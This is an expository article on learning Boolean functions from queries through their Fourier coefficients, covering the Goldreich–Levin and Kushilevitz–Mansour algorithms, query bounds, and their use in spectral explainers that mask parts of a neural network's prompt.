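# Recovering low-degree Boolean functions from queries: the learning theory and what it guarantees for spectral explainers of neural networks

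## Boolean functions, their Fourier coefficients and three ways to learn them

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each of them on or off, and returns one output. Logic circuits, voting rules and yes/no classifiers are examples. A parity records whether an even or an odd number of the inputs in a chosen set are off. Every Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion, much as a sound wave can be written as a sum of pure tones. The mathematics goes back to Walsh in 1923. Muller seems to have been the first to use it on Boolean functions, in 1954, according to the historical notes in O'Donnell's textbook (2021).

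Computational learning theory applied the expansion to a problem in which an algorithm, called the learner, must find an unknown function f, or a good approximation to it, from a limited number of its values. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, dates the field to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant and the Fourier approach within it to a 1989 paper by Linial, Mansour and Nisan. The approach works well when a few large weights account for most of f, because the learner can search for those and ignore the rest. Most functions have no such structure. If coin flips decide every value of f, each weight typically has size about 2^(−n/2), and none stands out.

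### The Fourier expansion

Each input takes the value +1 or −1, and the Boolean cube is the set of all 2ⁿ strings x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n such values. For a set S of input positions, the parity function χ_S is the product of the inputs in S. It equals +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. There are 2ⁿ parities, one for each set S, including the constant 1 for the empty set.

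Any real-valued function f on the cube has exactly one expression of the form

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all sets S. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S. To see that such an expression exists, fix a string a and multiply together the n factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. The product is 1 at x = a and 0 at every other string. Multiply it by f(a), do the same for every a, and add up; the total agrees with f everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct inputs, since xᵢ² = 1 removes any square. Uniqueness is a matter of counting: the functions on the cube form a space of dimension 2ⁿ, and 2ⁿ parities can span it only if none of them is redundant.

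A single average recovers each coefficient:

f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)],

where E stands for the average over all 2ⁿ strings with equal weight. The reason is a cancellation. The product of χ_S and χ_T is itself a parity, on the inputs that lie in exactly one of S and T, because the shared inputs square to 1. A parity on a nonempty set is +1 on half of the cube and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. Multiply the expansion by χ_S, take the average, and every term vanishes except f̂(S). When f takes only the values ±1, f̂(S) is therefore the share of strings on which f and χ_S agree minus the share on which they differ.

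The same cancellation, applied to the square of the expansion, gives Parseval's identity, E[f(x)²] = Σ_S f̂(S)². If f takes values ±1, its squared coefficients therefore add up to 1. A coefficient is heavy if its absolute value is at least a threshold θ. As Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) point out in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, a ±1-valued function has at most 1/θ² heavy coefficients, however many inputs it has.

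The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. Its sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, and a sparse function has few. The spectral norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A function can be high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, the function of ten inputs that is −1 when all ten are −1 and +1 otherwise is logical AND if −1 stands for "true". All 1,024 of its coefficients are nonzero, but its spectral norm is just under 3, because one coefficient is close to 1 and each of the others has size 1/512. The parity of the same ten inputs also has degree 10, but its sparsity and spectral norm are both 1.

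The influence of an input xᵢ on f is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all sets that contain i. For a ±1-valued function, O'Donnell shows that the influence equals the probability that flipping xᵢ changes the output at a random string. If the influence is zero, f does not depend on xᵢ.

### The selector

Let f have three inputs and the rule: if x₁ = +1, output x₂; otherwise output x₃. The first input selects which of the other two to pass on. The factor (1 + x₁)/2 is 1 when x₁ = +1 and 0 when x₁ = −1, and (1 − x₁)/2 does the reverse, so

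f(x) = (1 + x₁)/2 · x₂ + (1 − x₁)/2 · x₃ = (x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₃)/2.

The coefficient formula gives the same numbers. For S = {1, 2}, the coefficient is the average of f(x)·x₁x₂ over the cube. On the half where x₁ = +1, the output is x₂, so the product is always 1. On the other half, the product is −x₂x₃, which averages to zero. The coefficient is therefore 1/2.

| Set S | f̂(S) | f̂(S)² | Adds to the influence of |
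|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | x₂ |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | x₁ and x₂ |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | x₃ |
| {1, 3} | −1/2 | 1/4 | x₁ and x₃ |
| the other four sets | 0 | 0 | none |

The squares add up to 1, by Parseval's identity. The degree is 2, the sparsity 4 and the spectral norm 2. Each input has influence 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The flipping definition gives the same value, since changing x₁ changes the output exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, and changing x₂ changes it exactly when x₁ = +1, each of which happens half the time. At threshold θ = 1/2, Parseval's identity implies that a function has at most four heavy coefficients, and the selector has exactly four.

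The selector also has the largest spectral norm possible for a ±1-valued function of degree 2. O'Donnell gives as an exercise that the coefficients of a ±1-valued function of degree k are all whole multiples of 2^(1−k), so its spectral norm is at most 2^(k−1), which is 2 when k = 2.

A function of three inputs has only eight values, so they can all be written out. The difficulty starts when the same small rule is hidden among many irrelevant inputs. Servedio gives an example with 1,000 inputs, where the function outputs the opposite of x₃₇₅ if x₁ is true and x₈₈₈ otherwise. This is a selector with one input negated. It still has four nonzero coefficients, each of size 1/2, but there are now 2^1000 sets of inputs they could belong to. Even if the learner knows that the degree is 2, there are 500,501 sets of at most two inputs to consider.

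### Three kinds of access

The difficulty of the search depends on how the learner can get information about f. With a membership query, the learner chooses any string x and receives f(x). The name comes from treating f as a set of strings and asking whether x is a member. With a random example, the learner receives a pair (x, f(x)) in which x is drawn at random. With a statistical query, the learner sees no individual strings. It specifies a property of random examples and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the property's average. Kearns introduced statistical queries as a way to design algorithms that tolerate random errors in the data, since noise affects an average less than it affects a single example. For the selector, a learner might ask how often f(x) equals x₂. The true frequency is 3/4, so with τ = 0.1 any answer from 0.65 to 0.85 is valid.

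Membership queries are the strongest of the three. A learner that has them can generate its own random examples by setting each input with a coin toss and querying the resulting string. Averaging over random examples is in turn enough to answer statistical queries. A bound that Zhang (2024) uses for Fourier coefficients in *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* implies that 738 random examples are enough to estimate the average of a ±1-valued quantity to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

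Parities show how much the learner loses at each step down. Suppose f has four inputs, and the learner knows that f is the parity of some subset S of them but does not know which of the 16 possible subsets it is. Let the true subset be S = {1, 3}.

With membership queries, the learner can set one input to −1 and the rest to +1. The answer is −1 exactly when that input belongs to S. Four such queries, one per input, return −1, +1, −1, +1, so S contains the first and third inputs. For n inputs this takes n queries, and no method can do it with fewer, because each answer is one bit and there are 2ⁿ candidate sets.

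Random examples give the same information less directly. Suppose the first string is (−1, −1, +1, +1), for which f = −1. An odd number of the positions holding −1 must then be in S, so S contains exactly one of 1 and 2, which leaves eight candidates. The string (+1, −1, −1, +1) also gives −1, so S contains exactly one of 2 and 3, which leaves four. The string (−1, +1, +1, −1) gives −1 as well, so S contains exactly one of 1 and 4, and only {1, 3} and {2, 4} remain. Finally, (−1, +1, −1, −1) gives +1, so S contains an even number of 1, 3 and 4, which rules out {2, 4} and leaves {1, 3}. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and the system can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations.

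Random examples can give redundant equations, but rarely many. A wrong parity matches each random example with probability 1/2, so it matches all n + 10 examples with probability 2^(−n−10). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong parities, so the chance that any of them matches every example is below one in a thousand. For n = 1,000, this takes 1,010 examples and roughly a billion elementary steps, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

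A learner with only statistical queries cannot use Gaussian elimination, because it receives estimates of averages instead of individual labelled examples. To find S when f = χ_S, it can ask for the correlation of f with a guess χ_T, which is the average of f(x)χ_T(x). This is 1 if T = S and 0 otherwise, so a reply near 0 rules out only that one candidate. The learner can try all 16 sets when n = 4 but cannot try them all when n = 1,000, and Kearns proved that using other statistical queries does not make the problem feasible.

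### Accuracy, confidence and two kinds of cost

Learners usually don't have to recover f exactly. For a ±1-valued f, the accuracy parameter ε is the largest share of strings on which the learner's answer h may differ from f. The confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that h exceeds this error, because of unlucky examples or the learner's own random choices. Valiant's definition is called "probably approximately correct" learning, and δ corresponds to the "probably". δ is easier to reduce than ε because, as Servedio explains, a learner can run about log(1/δ) times and keep the answer that does best on a few fresh examples. Many theorems therefore fix δ at a constant or leave it out.

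For real-valued functions, Zhang measures accuracy by the average squared difference E[(h(x) − f(x))²]. By Parseval, this is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients of h and those of f, so learning f in this sense is the same as learning its coefficients. When f is Boolean, the sign of h can equal f on every input even though the squared error is not zero. For example, dropping the term −x₁x₃/2 from the selector gives a squared error of 1/4, but the sign of what remains, (x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₃)/2, agrees with the selector on all eight strings.

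Both notions need a distribution over strings. Valiant required success under every distribution. The Fourier results mostly assume the uniform distribution, under which each string has probability 2^(−n) or, equivalently, each input is an independent fair coin. The coefficient formula depends on this assumption, because parities of biased coins don't average to zero.

Learning algorithms also differ in two kinds of resource use, the number of queries or examples and the computing time. The computing time is at least as large as the number of examples, since reading each one takes at least one step, and it can be vastly larger. Servedio gives the example of functions of 1,000 inputs that depend on only three of them. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose the three inputs and 256 functions on each choice, which makes about 43 billion candidates. Servedio also quotes a general bound: given (ln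 N + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples, with probability 1 − δ, any of N candidates that fits all the examples has error at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, this is roughly 2,900 examples. Most of the computing time goes into finding a candidate that fits, and the obvious method tries the triples one by one. If the function depends on ten inputs, about 77,000 examples are enough, but the number of sets of inputs to try rises to 2.6 × 10²³.

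### A neural network as a function on the cube

A prompt can be divided into n parts, such as words, sentences, whole documents or image patches. Let xᵢ = +1 if part i stays and xᵢ = −1 if a neutral mask token replaces it, so that each string x in {−1, +1}ⁿ describes one masked version of the prompt. The masked-model function maps x to a single number computed from the network's output on that version. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this function to explain language models, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) has the same aim but uses fewer model runs. When the network classifies text, the number is the raw score of one class. When it generates text, *SPEX* measures how probable the original answer remains after masking. One of its examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and so 64 masked versions. The string (+1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1) masks "never",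 and the sentiment score drops from positive to negative.

The function is defined for a single prompt. Its values are real numbers, so its squared Fourier coefficients sum to the average of f², which need not be 1. Anyone with the prompt can build any of its 2ⁿ masked versions and run the network on it, without relying on random examples or looking inside the network. Membership queries, often an idealisation elsewhere in learning theory, are therefore available here.

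Each query takes a separate run of the model, because the function's value at one string does not determine its value at neighbouring strings. Tabulating the function for a prompt of only 20 parts takes 1,048,576 runs. The arithmetic afterwards takes little computation by comparison. A fast transform that O'Donnell describes turns the full table into all the coefficients with n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions, about 21 million for 20 parts. A learner that fixes all its masks in advance can run them in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the number of runs.

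## Finding the large Fourier coefficients by querying: the Goldreich–Levin algorithm

A learner that can choose its queries can find the heavy coefficients of f without tabulating f. The Goldreich–Levin theorem gives a randomized algorithm that, for any f with values between −1 and 1, lists every set S with |f̂(S)| ≥ θ, using a number of queries and computing steps polynomial in n and 1/θ.

### A cryptographic problem

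Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved the theorem in 1989 to solve a problem about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If p is one-way, someone who sees p(s) cannot feasibly recover the string s. Cryptographers wanted a hard-core bit, a single bit of information about s that stays unpredictable to anyone who sees p(s). They use such bits, for example, to stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. A fixed position of s may not work, because p(s) can reveal some positions even when the whole of s is hard to recover. Goldreich and Levin instead publish a random string r next to p(s) and take the parity of the bits of s at the positions that r marks.

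This bit is a parity function, as defined in the previous section. Let S be the set of positions where s has a 1, and write r with −1 at the marked positions and +1 elsewhere. The bit is then χ_S(r).

*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (Trevisan, 2004) shows why, for a one-way permutation p, predicting the bit is as hard as reversing p. Suppose a program guesses the bit from p(s) and r with probability 1/2 + ε, over random s and r. Then for at least a share ε/2 of the strings s, the program is right on at least 1/2 + ε/2 of the strings r. For each such s, the program's guess is a function f of r alone, and an attacker can make membership queries to f by running the program on any r. Since f agrees with χ_S on at least 1/2 + ε/2 of the strings, f̂(S) ≥ ε. An attacker who can list every parity with a coefficient of at least ε will therefore have s on the list.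 By Parseval's identity the list has at most 1/ε² entries, and the attacker can find s by applying p to each entry and comparing the result with p(s). A program that is right 51% of the time would let the attacker recover at least one string in 200, from lists of at most 10,000 candidates, so no such program exists if p is one-way.

The attacker needs a list because f may not determine a single parity. When f agrees with χ_S on more than 3/4 of the strings, the attacker can test whether input i is in S by querying f at a random r, flipping input i, querying again, and checking whether the answer changed. If both answers match χ_S, the answer changes exactly when i is in S. At least one answer is wrong with probability below 1/2, so a majority vote over many random r reliably determines whether i is in S. At 3/4 the test can fail, and several parities can fit equally well. For example, the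 selector agrees with each of x₂, x₁x₂, x₃ and −x₁x₃ on exactly 3/4 of the strings.

The last of those four has a negative coefficient. *Notes for Lecture 9* (Trevisan and Etesami, 2005) covers negative coefficients by running the algorithm on both f and −f. The group search below uses squared coefficients, so it finds coefficients of both signs in one run.

### Searching by groups

Learning theorists usually present the algorithm as a search that starts with all 2ⁿ sets in one group and repeatedly splits the groups. After j rounds, each group corresponds to a subset T of {1, …, j} and contains every set S whose members among the first j inputs are exactly those in T. The group's weight, W(T), is the sum of f̂(S)² over its sets.

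The search depends on a way to estimate W(T) without knowing any of the 2^(n−j) coefficients in it. Split a string x into y, its first j inputs, and z, the rest. Hold z fixed and average f(y, z)χ_T(y) over all y. By the cancellation that gives the coefficient formula, every set outside the group drops out, which leaves

g(z) = Σ f̂(S) χ_{S∖T}(z), summed over the sets S in the group.

This g is a function of the remaining n − j inputs, and its Fourier coefficients are exactly those of the group. Parseval's identity therefore gives W(T) = E[g(z)²]. One query cannot reveal g(z), which is itself an average over y. But g(z)² is the product of two such averages, so two independent draws y and y′ with the same z give

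W(T) = E[f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_T(y) χ_T(y′)].

The learner draws y, y′ and z at random, makes two queries, multiplies the answers by two known signs, and averages the results over many draws. The selector with j = 1 and T = {1} provides a check. The product is 1 when the two draws of x₁ agree and −x₂x₃, which averages to zero, when they differ. The expectation is therefore 1/2, which matches the sum of the squared coefficients, 1/4 + 1/4, for the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

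The two queries must share z. With a separate z for each query, the average would be f̂(T)², the square of one coefficient, and would leave out the rest of the group. The shared z is also why the method needs membership queries, because two random examples have the same last n − j inputs with probability only 2^−(n−j).

The search runs as follows:

1. Start with one group that contains every set.
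2. For j = 1, …, n, split each remaining group into the sets that contain j and the sets that do not.
3. Estimate the weight of each new group to within θ²/4, and drop the group if the estimate is below θ²/2.
4. After round n, each remaining group holds a single set. Output these sets.

Suppose all the estimates are accurate. If S is heavy, its group has weight at least θ² in every round, so the estimate is at least 3θ²/4 and the group stays. Every group that stays has weight at least θ²/4. The groups in a round are disjoint and their weights sum to at most 1, so at most 4/θ² of them stay. In the last round each weight is a single squared coefficient, so every set T in the output has |f̂(T)| ≥ θ/2.

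*Learning DNF Formulas* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) shows that with exact weights and a cutoff at θ², the limit would be 1/θ² groups per round. The factor of 4 comes from working with estimates. In both cases, Parseval's identity limits the number of groups, which could otherwise double in each of the n rounds.

### The number of queries

Each estimate is an average of quantities that equal ±1 when f does. To bring its error below θ²/4 with failure probability δ′, it takes 32 ln(2/δ′)/θ⁴ pairs of queries. There are n rounds with at most 8/θ² new groups in each. If the learner divides its allowed failure probability δ equally among all these estimates, the total is at most

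512 · (n/θ⁶) · ln(16n/(δθ²)) queries.

Hoza and Klivans (2018), in *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms*, give the same count without the constants, as n/θ⁶ times the logarithm of n/(δθ). The factor 1/θ⁶ is the product of 1/θ² from the number of groups and 1/θ⁴ from the accuracy that each estimate needs. Halving the threshold multiplies the count by about 64.

The learner can reuse one batch of pairs for all the groups in a round, because the strings (y, z) and (y′, z) do not depend on T, which enters only through the signs χ_T(y) and χ_T(y′). This reduces the count to about n/θ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

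### The selector among 1,000 inputs

Servedio's selector with 1,000 inputs outputs −x₃₇₅ if x₁ = +1 and x₈₈₈ otherwise. Its four nonzero coefficients are on the sets {375}, {1, 375}, {888} and {1, 888}, and each has squared value 1/4. With θ = 1/2, the search drops any group with an estimated weight below 1/8.

Round 1 splits the sets by whether they contain input 1. Each half holds two of the four sets and has weight 1/2, so the search keeps both. In rounds 2 to 374, every split puts all of a group's weight on one side, and the search drops the other side. At input 375, each of the two groups splits into two, making four. The number stays at four at input 888, because each group again has all its weight on one side of the split.

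| Rounds | Members so far of the groups kept | Weight of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 374 | none; {1} | 1/2 |
| 375 to 887 | none; {1}; {375}; {1, 375} | 1/4 |
| 888 to 1,000 | {888}; {1, 888}; {375}; {1, 375} | 1/4 |

The search makes 6,498 weight estimates. For an overall failure probability of 1%, the formula above requires 8,024 pairs of queries per estimate. That comes to about 104 million queries if each group has its own samples, or 16 million if the groups in a round share samples.

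These are worst-case figures, and people who run the search often use far fewer queries. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied it to TurboAE, a neural network that encodes messages so that they survive transmission errors. The network has 2^100 possible inputs, and the researchers set the number of queries to 800. They chose that number and the threshold by trial, running the search ten times at each of seven settings from 10 to 800 queries. With too few queries, the search returned a wrong list for one of the network's three output blocks. The researchers did not derive these settings from the theorem, so their confidence in the final list rests on the fact that repeated runs converged.

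### Random groups and the best possible count

The search above groups sets by which of the first j variables they contain. A faster method, which Levin published in 1993, groups them at random. The learner picks m random strings r₁, …, r_m, multiplies the strings in each subset together coordinate by coordinate, and queries f on the 2^m products. A parity's value on a product of strings is the product of its values on the individual strings. The m signs χ_S(r₁), …, χ_S(r_m) therefore determine χ_S on all 2^m strings, and sets with the same signs fall into the same bucket. A fast Fourier transform of the 2^m answers gives the sum of f̂(S) over the sets in each bucket.

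To identify the set S behind a large bucket, the learner flips input i in all 2^m strings and queries them again. The contribution of S changes sign if i is in S and stays the same otherwise. These queries therefore test input i for every bucket at once.

For the selector among 1,000 inputs, m = 6 gives 64 buckets. Two given sets share a bucket with probability 1/64, so the four heavy sets all land in different buckets with probability at least 1 − 6/64, about 91%. If they do, four buckets each hold ±1/2 and the rest hold 0. The original batch and the 1,000 flipped ones, 64 × 1,001 = 64,064 queries in total, are then enough to identify all four sets.

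The first 64 queries are enough to find how large the four coefficients are, and the remaining 64,000 identify the inputs they belong to. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a learner can approximate the sizes of the t largest coefficients, without finding their sets, using a number of queries that depends on t and the accuracy but not on n. The paper uses this result to let someone with only random examples check a list of heavy coefficients supplied by an untrusted party.

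In most functions, unlike the selector, many small coefficients add noise to each bucket. The 2^m strings are pairwise independent, meaning any two behave like independent random strings, except for the string of all +1s from the empty subset. The sum in a bucket therefore differs from its heavy coefficient by more than γ with probability only about 1/(2^m γ²). With γ = θ/4, using on the order of 1/θ² buckets makes this probability a small constant.

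Single flips are still unreliable at that size, so the learner can repeat the flipping test from about log n random starting points and take a majority vote for each input. This takes about n log n batches of 1/θ² queries each. In Trevisan's version of the proof, the learner tries every possible combination of the m signs of the unknown parity. Each combination corresponds to one bucket, so the two procedures do the same computation.

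*More Efficient PAC-Learning of DNF with Membership Queries Under the Uniform Distribution* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 1999) refined Levin's method. Hoza and Klivans report that one algorithm in this line of work finds all the heavy coefficients with (n/θ²) · log(n/(δθ)) queries. Another removes the logarithmic factor but has a weaker guarantee. If there is a heavy coefficient, its list contains at least one with probability 1/2.

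An information argument shows that no method can do much better for general f. Choose a secret set S at random, and let f be χ_S with each value flipped independently with probability (1 − θ)/2. The coefficient f̂(S) is then θ, apart from a fluctuation of about 2^(−n/2). Each answer matches χ_S with probability (1 + θ)/2, so it carries at most θ² bits of information about S. Identifying S takes n bits, so the learner needs about n/θ² queries, even if it chooses each one based on earlier answers. The learner may output a list of candidates, but this saves only about log₂(4/θ²) of the n bits.

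With unlimited computing time, a learner could use random examples instead of queries and need nearly the same number. Estimating all 2^1000 coefficients of a ±1-valued function of 1,000 inputs to within 1/8, with 99% confidence that every estimate is that accurate, takes about 89,400 random examples. These are enough to list every coefficient of size 1/2, but the learner would have to compute 2^1000 averages. Queries therefore save computing time here but do little to reduce the amount of data.

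The argument does not apply to quantum computers, which can query a superposition of all the strings at once. *Quantum algorithms for the Goldreich-Levin learning problem* (Li, 2020) describes a circuit that outputs each set S with probability f̂(S)². Running it about 1/θ⁴ times finds the heavy coefficients, regardless of n. This would help with an explainer only if the network ran on a quantum computer.

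### Fixing all the queries in advance

A learner can run all its masks in parallel only if none of them depends on earlier answers, a property learning theorists call non-adaptivity. The group search is non-adaptive if all the groups in a round share the same samples. The strings for round j are then uniformly random pairs that agree after position j, so the learner can draw the pairs for all n rounds before it makes any query. The groups it tests in round j still depend on the results of round j − 1, so the arithmetic after the queries has to go round by round. The bucket method is also non-adaptive, since the learner can draw its random strings and flips at the start.

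Both methods use a number of queries proportional to n. Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, showed that a non-adaptive learner needs far fewer if it only has to find heavy coefficients on sets of at most k inputs. The learner flips random batches of inputs, including each input in a batch independently with probability 1/(4k). If input i is in S, the bucket's sign changes in more than 3/4 of the batches that include i, because the other members of S are rarely flipped as well. If i is not in S, the sign changes in at most 1/4 of those batches. About k log n batches are then enough to classify all n inputs together.

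All the signs for a heavy set must be right at once, so each batch must also be larger by a factor of about k log n. The total is k² log² n/θ² queries, up to smaller logarithmic factors. To remove false candidates, Feldman repeats the procedure with fresh random strings and keeps the sets that appear in at least a third of the repetitions. A heavy set appears in each repetition with probability at least 1/2, while any given set with a coefficient below θ/2 does so with probability at most 1/8.

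For k = 2, the factor k² log² n is about 400 when n = 1,000 and about 1,600 when n is a million. The information argument also gives a lower bound here. Identifying a set of k inputs takes about k log₂(n/k) bits, so any method needs at least about k log₂(n/k)/θ² queries.

| Method | Order of the number of queries | Fixed in advance? | Coefficients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group search, separate samples | n/θ⁶ | no | all heavy ones |
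| Group search, samples shared within a round | n/θ⁴ | yes | all heavy ones |
| Random buckets (Bshouty and colleagues) | n/θ² | yes | all heavy ones |
| Random buckets with random flips (Feldman) | k² log² n/θ² | yes | heavy ones on at most k inputs |

The first three rows leave out logarithmic factors. Hoza and Klivans also give a version that needs a number of random bits proportional to n, compared with about n² for the standard version, but it takes about n/θ¹¹ queries. This version would be a poor choice for an explainer, since generating random bits takes almost no compute compared with running a model.

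### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes no assumption about the degree or sparsity of f, so the heavy sets can be of any size. *A Near-Optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin Algorithm* (Briët and Castro-Silva, 2025) states a version for every function whose values have absolute value at most 1. With probability 1 − δ, the list contains every coefficient of size at least θ and none smaller than θ/2. For fixed θ and δ, the number of queries is proportional to n log n.

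A function with values outside [−1, 1] has to be rescaled first, and θ shrinks by the same factor. If a network's scores range from −10 to 10 and the goal is to find every coefficient of size at least 1, θ is 0.1 in the formulas. Non-uniform input distributions need a separate analysis.

The search tolerates some wrong answers. In *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022), the learner queries a corrupted function f + e instead of f, where the error e has size at most 1 everywhere and at most ω on all but a fraction η of the strings. Each coefficient is an average, so the corruption changes it by at most η + (1 − η)ω. For example, if 1% of the answers are off by as much as 1 and the rest by at most 0.05, no coefficient changes by more than 0.06. The learner can compensate by lowering its threshold.

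The guarantee depends on Parseval's identity, which limits how many parities can correlate with f. That limit does not extend to quadratic patterns, in which the sign depends on products of pairs of 0/1 inputs as well as on single inputs. A function can correlate noticeably with exponentially many quadratic patterns, so no short list can contain them all. Briët and Castro-Silva give an algorithm that finds a single quadratic pattern whose correlation with f is close to the best possible, using about n² log n queries for a fixed accuracy. Any method needs at least on the order of n² queries, because it takes that many bits to specify a quadratic pattern.

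The theorem does not limit how much of f's Fourier weight lies in coefficients below the threshold. For example, suppose f has 1,000 inputs arranged in 500 pairs, and f is −1 if the number of pairs with both inputs equal to −1 is odd, and +1 otherwise. The rule is short, but all 2^1000 coefficients have size 2^(−500). With θ = 0.1, a group in round j has weight 2^(−j), so the search can keep as many as 256 groups in round 8 but drops all of them by round 9. It returns an empty list, which is correct because f has no heavy coefficients, but does not help to predict f.

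The learner can detect this problem by estimating each listed coefficient from random queries, adding up the squares, and comparing the sum with E[f²]. The difference is the mean squared error of the approximation that uses only the listed coefficients. Lowering θ may reduce this error, but even the best methods need four times as many queries each time θ is halved. For small decision trees a short list is enough, because a few heavy coefficients account for most of the Fourier weight.

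## Learning decision trees from their large coefficients: the Kushilevitz–Mansour theorem

A decision tree computes a function by testing one input bit at a time. Each test selects one of two branches, and the label of the leaf reached is the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves, and its depth is the number of tests on its longest path. In the early 1990s Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed that a learner with membership queries can learn any small tree in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. Their learner finds the large Fourier coefficients, estimates them, and predicts with the sign of the resulting weighted sum of parities.

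The proof shows that a small decision tree has a small spectral norm, and that a function with a small spectral norm is close to a sum of a few parities. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) present it for students in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*.

### From a small norm to a short list

Let f have spectral norm L, and keep only the coefficients of size at least ε/L. At most L²/ε coefficients qualify, because each adds at least ε/L to a sum that equals L. Let h be the sum of the kept terms. By Parseval's identity, its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. Each of these is smaller than ε/L, so

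E[(f − h)²] = Σ f̂(S)² ≤ (ε/L) · Σ |f̂(S)| ≤ ε,

where both sums run over the dropped sets. The number of inputs does not enter.

The learner estimates the kept coefficients from random queries, and an error of γ in one estimate adds γ² to the squared error. Its ±1 prediction is the sign of the sum g. Wherever the sign is wrong, g differs from f by at least 1, so the share of wrong predictions is at most the squared error.

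### From a small tree to a small norm

For a leaf at depth d, the function that is 1 on the strings that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of d factors (1 ± xᵢ)/2. Expanding the product gives 2^d parities with coefficients ±2^(−d), so this indicator function has spectral norm 1. Every string reaches exactly one leaf, so the tree's function is the sum of its m leaf indicators, each multiplied by the leaf's label of +1 or −1. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the tree's function has spectral norm at most m.

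*The Spectral Norm of Finite Functions* (Bellare, 1991) gives a different proof, by induction from the root, that also covers trees whose tests are parities of several inputs. If the root tests χ, then f = (1 + χ)/2 · f₊ + (1 − χ)/2 · f₋, where f₊ and f₋ are the functions of the two subtrees. Multiplying a function by a parity moves its coefficients to other sets without changing their absolute values, so the norm of f is at most the norm of f₊ plus the norm of f₋. The leaves can also be labeled with parities, since a parity has norm 1, as a constant label does.

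Parity tests can make a tree far smaller. Suppose the 1,000 inputs encode two 500-digit binary numbers, and f reports whether the first is at least as large as the second. A parity tree can test whether the leading digits differ. If they do, the tree ends at a leaf that outputs the first number's digit, and if not, it moves on to the next position. This tree has 501 leaves, and the spectral norm of f is also exactly 501. A tree that tests single inputs needs at least 2^500 leaves. When the two numbers are equal, the path must test every digit of the first number that is 1, since changing that digit alone changes the answer. Any two different numbers have a position where one has a 1 and the other a 0, so pairing each number with itself gives inputs that end at different leaves.

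### The theorem, checked on the selector

For a ±1-valued f with spectral norm at most L, the Kushilevitz–Mansour learner outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function that disagrees with f on at most an ε fraction of the strings. It runs in time polynomial in n, L, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A tree with m leaves has spectral norm at most m. Trevisan and Etesami set the search threshold to θ = ε/(2m), which leaves half of the allowed error for the estimates. The fastest search needs about n/θ² queries, so the total is on the order of nm²/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

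The obvious tree for the selector tests x₁ and then x₂ or x₃, so it has four leaves and the bound on the norm is 4, but the true norm is 2. Bellare's version of the bound also gives 2, because the tree can stop after testing x₁ and label its two leaves x₂ and x₃. With ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the first step allows up to 40 coefficients, and the selector has four.

A learner that knows only that the tree has at most four leaves must search at θ = 0.0125, although every nonzero coefficient has size 1/2. The number of queries is proportional to 1/θ², so this search makes 1,600 times as many as a search at θ = 1/2 would. Estimating the coefficients takes far fewer queries. About 1,070 random queries give all four coefficients to within 0.11 with 99% confidence, and the sum of the four terms is then wrong by at most 0.45 at any string. Since this error is less than 1, the sign of the sum recovers the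 selector exactly.

### Query counts for trees of bounded depth

A learner can recover every shallow tree exactly. A tree of depth d has degree at most d, so its coefficients are whole multiples of 2^(1−d). The learner can search with threshold θ = 2^(1−d) and round each estimate to the nearest multiple. Parseval's identity implies that at most 4^(d−1) coefficients are nonzero. Feldman's search for heavy coefficients on small sets takes about 4^d · log² n queries, and a later reduction removes one log n factor.

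*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) compares the known algorithms and adds two new ones. The counts below omit factors polynomial in d.

| Algorithm | Uses randomness? | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kushilevitz–Mansour, derandomized | no | 2^(18d+o(d)) · log n |
| Feldman, with the later reduction | yes | 4^d · log n |
| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, two rounds | yes | 4^d + 2^d · log n |
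| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, deterministic | no | 2^(5.83d) + 2^(2d+o(d)) · log n |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | either | 2^d · log n |

The two-round algorithm first reduces the number of inputs by grouping them. A tree of depth d depends on fewer than V = 2^d inputs. The learner assigns the n inputs at random to 8V² groups and always gives the members of a group the same value. For the selector among 1,000 inputs, V = 4 gives 128 groups, and the chance that any two of the three relevant inputs share a group is below 3%. The learner then runs Feldman's algorithm on the 128 grouped inputs. From the result it can find, for each relevant group, two strings that differ only in that group and give different outputs.

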